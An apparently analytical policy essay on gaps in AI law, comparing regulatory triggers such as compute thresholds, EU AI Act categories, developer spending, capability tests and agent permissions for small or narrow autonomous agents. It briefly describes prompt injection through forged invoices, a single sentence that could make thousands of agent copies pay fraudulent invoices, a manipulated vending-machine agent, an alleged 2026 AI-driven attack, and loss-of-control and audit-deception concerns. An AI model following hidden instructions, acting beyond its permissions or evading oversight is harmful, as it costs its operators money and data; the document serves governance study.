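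The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The case therefore depends on what the company knew and did, and the court doesn't have to decide how much agency the models had. This avoids a difficulty with the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, because Fischer and Presta say that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself.

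The same reasoning could apply to a small model or a badly supervised weak agent if the danger to the public was serious enough. But public nuisance is a standard rather than a rule, so a developer can't look up in advance which safeguards would be sufficient.

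## Which systems fall outside every category

The models in the 2026 incidents were almost certainly general-purpose, and most were probably large enough for the EU's systemic-risk tier. Smaller or narrower systems can also act without supervision, and some of them meet none of the triggers in AI law. Six very different systems show where the gaps are:

- a frontier model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that people use only through a chat window
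- the same model with tools and the passwords to a company's email and cloud accounts
- a protein-design model like the largest version of ESM3, trained with about 10^24 FLOP
- a narrow agent, trained by reinforcement learning with less than 10^23 FLOP, that outperforms any person at one job, such as planning deliveries or defending a computer network
- a small language model that runs in a loop with a payment account and a command line
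- a fixed script that runs every night and deletes customer accounts that have been inactive for two years

The small language model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. That compute costs about $13,000 by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of chip costs.

In the table, "contested" means that the result depends on a disputed or non-binding reading of the law. The table omits the agent bills because none has become law.

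| System | Compute thresholds (10^25 and 10^26) | EU general-purpose category | Annex XIII designation | Listed uses and decisions about people | Sector rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, chat only | Above both | Yes | Not needed | Only for a listed use (contested) | No |
| Same model with tools and passwords | Above both | Yes | Not needed | Only for a listed use (contested) | Only for a covered function |
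| Protein-design model | Below both | Probably not (contested) | Only if general-purpose (contested) | No | No |
| Capable narrow agent | Below both | No | No | Only for a listed use (contested for network defence) | Only for a covered function |
| Small language model in a loop | Below both | Probably not (contested) | Almost certainly not | Only for a listed use (contested) | Only for a covered function |
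| Fixed script | No training | No | No | Not in the EU; in Colorado, if it influences a covered decision | Only for a covered function |

### The contested results

The largest dispute is about systems that people can use for almost anything, including both versions of the frontier model and the small language model. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. Before the draft, it was unclear whether the provider's description of the intended use was decisive. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the alternative, that authorities could look at how people actually use an agent.

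The draft guidelines aren't binding, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls them the best available guide to how authorities will act. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*.

Under the draft's approach, a company that advertises a small agent as able to do anything would have all the high-risk duties from December 2027. A rival that sold the same agent, with the same access to bank accounts, only for paying invoices would have almost none.

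It's also debatable whether the small language model is general-purpose. Its training compute is below the Commission's 10^23 FLOP figure, but the law firm Freshfields notes that a model below it can still qualify if it is general enough. A court would have to decide whether such a small model performs a wide range of tasks competently.

Even if the model qualified, its provider would owe only the category's basic duties, which don't limit what an agent can spend. Whether the protein model qualifies matters more, because the Commission can designate it only if it does.

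### The same model with and without tools

The two versions of the frontier model get the same model-level classification, because adding tools takes no training compute and the model was already general-purpose. But the version with passwords has far more agency, since it can delete a server on its own.

A provider that adds the tools itself should update its systemic-risk assessment. If a customer adds them, the provider may never find out, and the customer has few duties under the AI Act unless the agent has a listed use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act's duties on human oversight and robustness therefore do not apply to most deployed agents. It also finds no general requirement for a person to approve consequential actions that are hard to reverse, such as making payments, releasing code or changing passwords.

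### The capable narrow agent

A narrow agent can become very good at its job with little training compute. By the 6 × P × D formula, a simple network with 10 million parameters could train on a quadrillion simulated situations using only 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Take an agent that defends a water company's computer network. It watches the traffic and, when it detects an attack, cuts off the affected computers within seconds. It avoids most of the triggers before anyone considers what it could damage:

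1. Its training compute is far below the thresholds in the EU and the US states.
2. It produces network settings instead of language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. It does only one kind of work, so it doesn't fit the underlying definition either.
3. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models under Annex XIII, so it can't designate this one, however autonomous the agent is.
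4. Colorado's law excludes cybersecurity, and the agent makes no decisions about people's jobs, homes or credit.

This leaves the EU's list of high-risk uses, which includes some systems in critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists three conditions from the draft guidelines. The system must be a safety component, help to manage or operate one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and be used by an organisation that a member state has designated a "critical entity". The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another that the government hasn't designated.

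The defence agent probably isn't a safety component at either company. The European Commission's draft excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, and one of its examples is a decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time.

The Commission's reading is probably stronger than the opposing one, because the AI Act's recitals distinguish cybersecurity components from safety components. But the agent is arguably a safety component, since the amended Act includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property. If the agent mistook a software update for an attack and cut off the computer that controls the pumps, a town could lose its water supply. The agent would qualify if it also stopped the pumps when the pressure became dangerous, because it would then have a safety function of its own.

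A delivery-planning agent is easier to classify. Under the draft, an agent that gives each job to the nearest driver generally isn't high-risk, while one that gives the best shifts to the most punctual drivers is. This distinction is a sensible protection against unfair treatment at work, but it doesn't depend on how many lorries the agent directs or whether anyone approves its plans. An agent that doesn't score drivers could therefore fall outside the high-risk category even if it could empty supermarket shelves by sending 400 lorries of food to the wrong cities.

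Sector rules would apply if the agent drove the lorries itself, because they cover driving but not planning where people drive.

### The weak autonomous system

The small language model ranks near the bottom on every measure of power. Its training compute is about 1/550 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/5,500 of the states' threshold. It would probably do badly on difficult benchmarks and long tasks, so the Commission would struggle to show that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Having many business users might not be enough for a designation either.

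Paying invoices and running commands aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Even fewer rules apply if somebody builds the agent at home for personal use. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the AI Act doesn't affect private use of AI systems.

This agent is risky because it has access to the command line, through which it can delete files, install programs and use any passwords stored on the computer. Its weakness can increase the risk, because a small model is more likely to accept a forged invoice as real or to follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in one. The law firm Steptoe lists such hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, among the main security risks of agents.

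The agent is also easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 3 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. An owner who runs a large model only on their own servers can watch for problems and switch it off, but nobody can do that for thousands of copies on other people's computers.

Running these copies can take a lot of compute, but none of it counts toward the legal total. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, so generating 6 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training on 2 trillion. Ten thousand copies that each produced 50 tokens a second would generate 6 trillion tokens in about 140 days.

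The fixed script also acts unattended and is just as easy to copy. The EU Act excludes the script because it follows rules that people wrote and infers nothing. This distinction is reasonable because the script's author can work out in advance which accounts it will delete, while the owner of the small language model can't list every command it might run. But both can destroy a customer database without much capability.

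Research on regulating agents often leaves out the same weak or narrow systems that the law does. Staes-Polet's *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* describes agents as general-purpose models with a scaffold on top, which excludes narrow agents and perhaps small language models. Gardhouse and colleagues explain the Act's definitions, then concentrate on agents that both use a systemic-risk model and have a high-risk use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. These choices are sensible for work on the most powerful systems.

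### What general law covers

There is a good case for leaving these gaps alone, because special rules cost money for every company they cover and most small agents will do little harm. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. They call the losses trivial but the implications for safety serious, because agents like this can fail unpredictably and people can easily manipulate them. Even so, a newspaper can recover from losses this small without an AI statute.

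Other laws apply regardless of the system's training compute or generality. Steptoe concludes that EU law already regulates agents extensively. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of harm. For example, a furniture shop might run the small language model as its bookkeeper. The agent could pay a forged invoice for €20,000, then delete the customer database while trying to free up disk space.

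Data protection law covers the deleted database fairly well. Accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach, so the shop normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours. The shop also already had a duty to protect the data, which should have meant keeping backups and limiting what the agent could delete. But data protection law doesn't cover the forged invoice.

The shop couldn't recover the €20,000 under product liability law either. The EU's new directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, mainly for injuries, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use for work. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the company that supplied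 the agent. If the shop built the agent itself from a free model, it may have nobody to claim against.

Contract law also matters when an agent makes a purchase its owner didn't want. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* examines whether such autonomous actions are valid under EU contract law. If the bookkeeping agent orders 500 sofas by mistake, either the shop using it or the seller will bear the loss. A rule that binds the shop would give it a reason to set a spending limit, but wouldn't prevent the first mistake.

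Computer-crime law is poorly suited to accidents because the main offences require intent. If the agent entered a supplier's system without permission, a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended it to. This would be easier if the owner knew about earlier break-ins and left the agent running.

Cybersecurity law covers the narrow agent better. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors, including water supply, to manage security risks and report significant incidents. A water company whose defence agent cut off its pumps would probably have to report the incident, even though the agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The furniture shop is probably outside NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products on the EU market, so it could cover an agent the shop bought but not one the shop built for itself. Most of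 the Act's duties start in December 2027.

Older rules can have gaps too. In April 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to banks' general risk management. Banks therefore have more specific guidance for conventional statistical models than for agents that move customers' money.

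### When copies, speed or access outweigh skill

General law works best when a harm is large enough to notice and small enough to repair. A weak system can cause harm outside that range if it has many copies, acts very fast or has access to something important.

Suppose each copy of the bookkeeping agent makes 40 payments a day, gets one in 2,000 wrong, and loses €250 each time. If 10,000 companies each run one copy, the losses average €5 a day per company and €50,000 a day in total, but each company sees an error only about once every 50 days. Few would investigate, let alone sue, so the supplier might not learn how much damage its product was doing.

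The copies can also fail together, because they share the same weaknesses. If a criminal found a sentence that made the model pay any invoice containing it, the same trick would probably work on most copies. If each of 10,000 copies could spend €2,000 a day, the loss could reach €20 million in one day. Human bookkeepers can be fooled too, but 10,000 of them are unlikely to fall for the same sentence on the same day.

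Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The update did so much damage because it went to millions of computers at once and ran with deep access to each, even though it had no intelligence or goals.

Speed can make human supervision useless. Knight Capital's faulty software kept trading for 45 minutes while its staff were at work. A network-defence agent has to act within seconds to be useful against an attack, which leaves no time for a person to approve each step. If the agent shuts off pumps, they may be off for hours before anyone reads the log.

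An agent's access limits how much damage it can do. Claude could lose only a modest sum at the newspaper because it was running a vending machine. An agent that was just as easy to trick, and no more capable, could lose thousands of times more if it controlled the company's main bank account. Similarly, even a weak agent with an administrator's password could lock everyone else out.

General law is probably enough for a single agent with a small budget and good backups. It is much less adequate for thousands of copies of the same agent, or for one with an administrator's password, because the damage may be impossible to repair. Apart from Annex XIII's criteria on tools and users, the AI-specific triggers barely measure an agent's budget, backups, number of copies or access.

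Nobody has reliable figures on how many small autonomous agents are running or how much harm they have done, so the urgency of this gap is hard to judge. The gap for narrow agents depends more on the sector. Cybersecurity law covers some of the water company's problem, but sending 400 lorries to the wrong cities probably isn't a security incident, so the supermarkets would mostly have to rely on their contracts with the delivery company.

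## Triggers based on developers, tested capabilities or combined properties

Lowering the compute threshold would be a poor way to cover the small and narrow systems that AI law leaves out. Sixteen H100 chips could train the small bookkeeping model from the previous section in about four weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as a threshold falls. Hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of AI chips already have no known owner.

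The main alternatives measure something else. Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds for foundation models into four types.

| Type | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US businesses with at most 10 employees keep fewer records of workplace injuries |
| Cost | Compute or money used to train a model | Chemical plants that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit |
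| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

They advise lawmakers to start with the type that matches the law's aim. A law meant to spare start-ups might use a trigger based on the number of employees, while one meant to discourage misuse might use test results. None of the four types covers what an agent has permission to do, because permissions belong to the system around a model. A trigger based on permissions would be a fifth, system-level type.

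A good trigger for agency-related risk would be known before harm occurs, hard to manipulate, easy to check and closely related to the risk. Each proposal does well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. They leave open what duties these developers would have, but mention possibilities ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

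Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after shipping it, so US law can regulate each drug as a product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law often regulates the whole firm. At an AI developer, a spy might steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A developer might also combine a capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it. Rules that cover one model at a time could miss all of these risks.

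Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain, combine and scaffold old ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or runs. Its reports would cover unreleased models, like the one in the Hugging Face attack, and small models from large companies. Anthropic almost certainly spends enough to qualify, so its duties could extend to Claude Haiku 4.5 regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

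Spending is known early and is fairly easy to check. A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious, since only five to ten US firms are at the frontier.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of developer-level triggers. They warn that measures such as headcount could miss small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek, and cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI research excludes those large companies but can still miss small developers, because a company can catch up cheaply, for instance through distillation.

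This trigger could miss both gap systems. The sample wording counts only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it contains a generality test. A company could spend $2 billion on a network-defence agent without being covered. The bookkeeping agent would be covered only if its developer happened to be very large. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately set narrow systems aside, and they admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

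California, New York and Illinois already combine two types of trigger. Training compute determines whether a developer falls under the law, and revenue determines whether it has additional duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a model-based trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step.

### Tested capabilities

A law could instead apply when a model passes a dangerous-capability test, for example by breaking into a realistic computer network without help. Such a test tracks the risk more closely than spending or compute does, and it would work for a distilled model as well as a huge one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would base its prohibitions on such capabilities.

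Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that a developer whose duties begin only after it finds a danger has a reason not to look for one. Dangerous capabilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should help to answer that question. They would cautiously consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities.

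Lawmakers can counter the incentive to avoid testing by making tests compulsory for developers above some threshold that is easier to measure, as the EU does above 10^25 FLOP. A developer can still lower the score by using a poor scaffold, but outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test, whereas checking training compute may require them to monitor the developer's chips.

Developers also need to know what the test is. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a developer can't tell in advance which capability will delay its model, and outsiders can't judge whether the decisions track any risk.

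Brundage and colleagues' audit proposal uses a relative definition, covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Nobody has to update the definition as models improve, but a year is a wide margin at the current pace. METR's time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, so if the best model's horizon is 40 hours, a model with a four-hour horizon is about a year behind. Like a moving compute threshold, the definition would also stop covering older models that were still just as dangerous.

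The audits would examine agency more closely than this definition does. They would cover unintended behaviour, such as pursuing the wrong goal, and systems that a company uses only internally. An audit's findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

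The definition excludes the network-defence agent because it isn't general-purpose. A capability trigger without that condition could cover it, provided that a regulator had a suitable test and testing were required. Capability tests are unlikely to cover the bookkeeping agent, because its danger comes from its access and its mistakes.

### Records from running models

*Beyond Training* examines what regulators could require while a model is running. It lists 20 mechanisms, of which six record what a system does, seven check that such records are true, and seven limit the system. Fifteen rely on technology that large AI providers already sell. For example, providers count the tokens in each request, trace requests to an account, and offer tools that check an agent's actions against a list of permissions.

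A law could base a trigger on the records these mechanisms produce, though the mechanisms aren't triggers themselves. The law might apply once an agent has used a certain amount of compute, or taken a certain number of actions, without a person's approval. Providers already collect much of this information for billing and security, so collecting it would cost them little.

The records depend on whoever runs the model, and when somebody runs a downloaded model at home, no provider keeps any. *Beyond Training* rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself. The individual ratings are approximate, since a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Further training can remove safeguards inside a model, though controls on a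 provider's platform may survive.

Inference compute would also be a poor measure for either gap system. The bookkeeping model has 1.5 billion parameters, so at 50 tokens a second it uses about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require reports on models that run at 10^18 FLOP per second. Even if a regulator added together all copies of the bookkeeping model, almost seven million would have to be running to reach that figure. The network-defence agent has only 10 million parameters and would use even less compute at 1,000 decisions a second. A regulator would learn far more by counting payments, deletions or disconnected computers.

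### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls autonomy strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system can do a wide range of tasks, including some the developer never trained it for. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. His tiers depend on how many of the three are strong.

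| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two | Register with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits, with official approval |
| 3 | All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
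| 4 | Any model above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre also reserves the strictest liability for systems with all three properties. Victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and could claim full damages from any responsible company. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, low in compute or safe.

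Unlike the previous proposals, these tiers would probably cover both gap systems. The network-defence agent has strong autonomy and intelligence, so it would need registration, a safety case and audits, but it would keep ordinary liability because it is narrow. Aguirre gives a small language model as an example of a system that is general but neither autonomous nor capable. Putting that model in a loop with a payment account adds autonomy and moves it into tier 2 as well.

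This is a lot of regulation for a bookkeeping agent whose model cost about $13,000 to train. The tiers also depend on how many properties a system has, regardless of what it can access. The bookkeeping agent might be in the same tier whether it could spend €50 a day or empty the shop's account.

Including systems that somebody could easily make autonomous lets a regulator classify a model before customers add tools. But a frontier model with only a chat window would then probably be in the same top tier as the version with a company's passwords. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that GPT-4 did not have strong autonomy. A programmer can put almost any leading model of late 2026 in a working agent loop, so autonomy would no longer help much to distinguish between language models.

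Companies could also dispute the classification. One property can decide whether a company faces strict liability, so its lawyers would have a strong reason to argue that the system falls slightly short on that property. Aguirre wants companies and non-profits to develop standards for the terms, and an agency or accredited auditor to approve each claim.

Aguirre's compute ceiling is harder to avoid by distillation than existing thresholds, because a student model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher. The student in the earlier example would count as using just over 10^26 operations, compared with about 10^24 under EU rules. Enforcing the ceiling still depends on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposal includes chip tracking, licences and kill switches, but no measures for detecting hidden facilities.

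### Permissions and reversibility

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rules built around discrete models or systems can deal with agents, because much of the risk arises from where and how people deploy them. A system-level trigger would address this directly, since it would depend on what an agent can do without approval and whether anyone could undo its actions.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests measuring the permissions of agents that carry out AI research. It links broader permissions to more likely and more severe loss of control, since agents with those permissions can run larger experiments and start more agents. It singles out the compute that agents can allocate at their own discretion. Unlike training compute, this measures how much power a company has delegated to its agents. Two companies could use the same model, but one might let it start experiments of up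 to 100 chip-hours and the other up to a million.

For ordinary agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. It would define permissions by operation as well as by tool, so an agent might be allowed to read certain rows of a database but not change them. An agent would need separate permission to pass its permissions on to another agent. A law could apply the same distinction by imposing duties when an agent can take high-stakes or irreversible actions without approval.

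Such a trigger would cover the bookkeeping agent because it has a payment account and a command line, and the network-defence agent because it can cut off the computer that controls the pumps. It might also cover the fixed script that deletes customer accounts, unless the law applied only to AI. It would leave out Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, however long the agent ran.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the action. If an agent deletes a shop's customer database, the shop can usually restore it if it made a backup last night, but not if it never made one. The shop could therefore move in or out of the category by changing whether it keeps backups, without changing the agent.

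Permissions can be hard to inspect, too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems, then applies the results to five commercial agents. Asking users to approve each action takes a lot of their time, while letting a language model decide makes the decisions less transparent. An inspector can read a spending limit that software enforces, but can't be sure what a language model will approve.

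### The trade-off between closeness and timing

The table compares the triggers on the four tests, with training compute included for reference.

| Trigger | Known before harm? | Hard to manipulate? | Cheap to check? | Close to agency-related risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Partly; distillation avoids it | Fairly | Only through competence at long tasks |
| Research spending | Yes, from budgets | Fairly | Yes | No |
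| Tested capability | Usually, after training | No, if the developer chooses the setup | No | Partly; shows what a model could do |
| Inference records | Only once the system is running | Only on a provider's platform | Yes, on a platform | Actions yes, compute no |
| Aguirre's three properties | Mostly, before release | No, they need judgement | No | Partly; ignores permissions |
| Permissions and reversibility | Yes, but they can change at any time | No, if the deployer reports them | Only where software enforces them | Yes |

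The measures closest to agency become available last. A developer knows its research budget a year ahead, its training compute before the run starts, and the model's test results only after training. The bookkeeping agent has no permissions until the shop connects its bank account, and no one knows what the agent will do until it acts. By then, a regulator may have only minutes to prevent harm.

The later measures also depend more on the deployer. A regulator can question ten large developers about their spending, but it can't question every shop that connects an agent to its bank account. The shop may not understand the model, and it can change the agent's permissions right after an inspection. Measuring autonomy better wouldn't solve this problem, because the shop decides how much autonomy to grant.

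Other organisations can sometimes supply the evidence. A bank can see that it has given an agent access to an account, and can cap the agent's payments. A cloud company can record who can delete a database. The deployer would find these records harder to falsify than its own answers to a questionnaire, but they wouldn't cover files on its own computer.

### Joining a cheap filter to a closer test

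Regulators can combine measures. Heim and Koessler's two-stage scheme uses compute as an easy-to-apply filter before testing, and it could also filter by research spending.

Under this arrangement, no one examines the two gap systems, so it needs a second filter for deployers. The filter could be one question: can the agent, without a person's approval, spend more than a set amount, delete data that has no backup, or cut off a service that other people rely on? Deployers who answer yes would have to test the agent on a copy of their systems and show that software enforces the limits, while the rest would have no further duties.

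Suppose 10,000 companies each use one agent, and 600 of those agents can do one of these things. The question costs €10 to answer and the closer test costs €2,000, so testing every agent would cost €20 million. If 570 of those 600 companies correctly answer yes and another 130 answer yes by mistake, 700 agents go on to the closer test. The questions and tests together cost €1.5 million, but 30 agents that needed the test never get it.

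A regulator could find some of those 30 through incident reports and records from banks or cloud companies. It could also test a random sample of the companies that answered no, to measure how often the filter fails. Lawmakers should expect to revise the filter, and Bommasani and colleagues advise them to make sure they can change both the metric and its value.

The two filters would work better if developers passed on their test results. A shop that knew its model followed hidden instructions in 3% of forged invoices could set a lower payment limit or require approval for new suppliers. A shop that downloaded a free model from a hobbyist might have no test results, and would then have to set its limits as if the model could make any mistake its permissions allowed.
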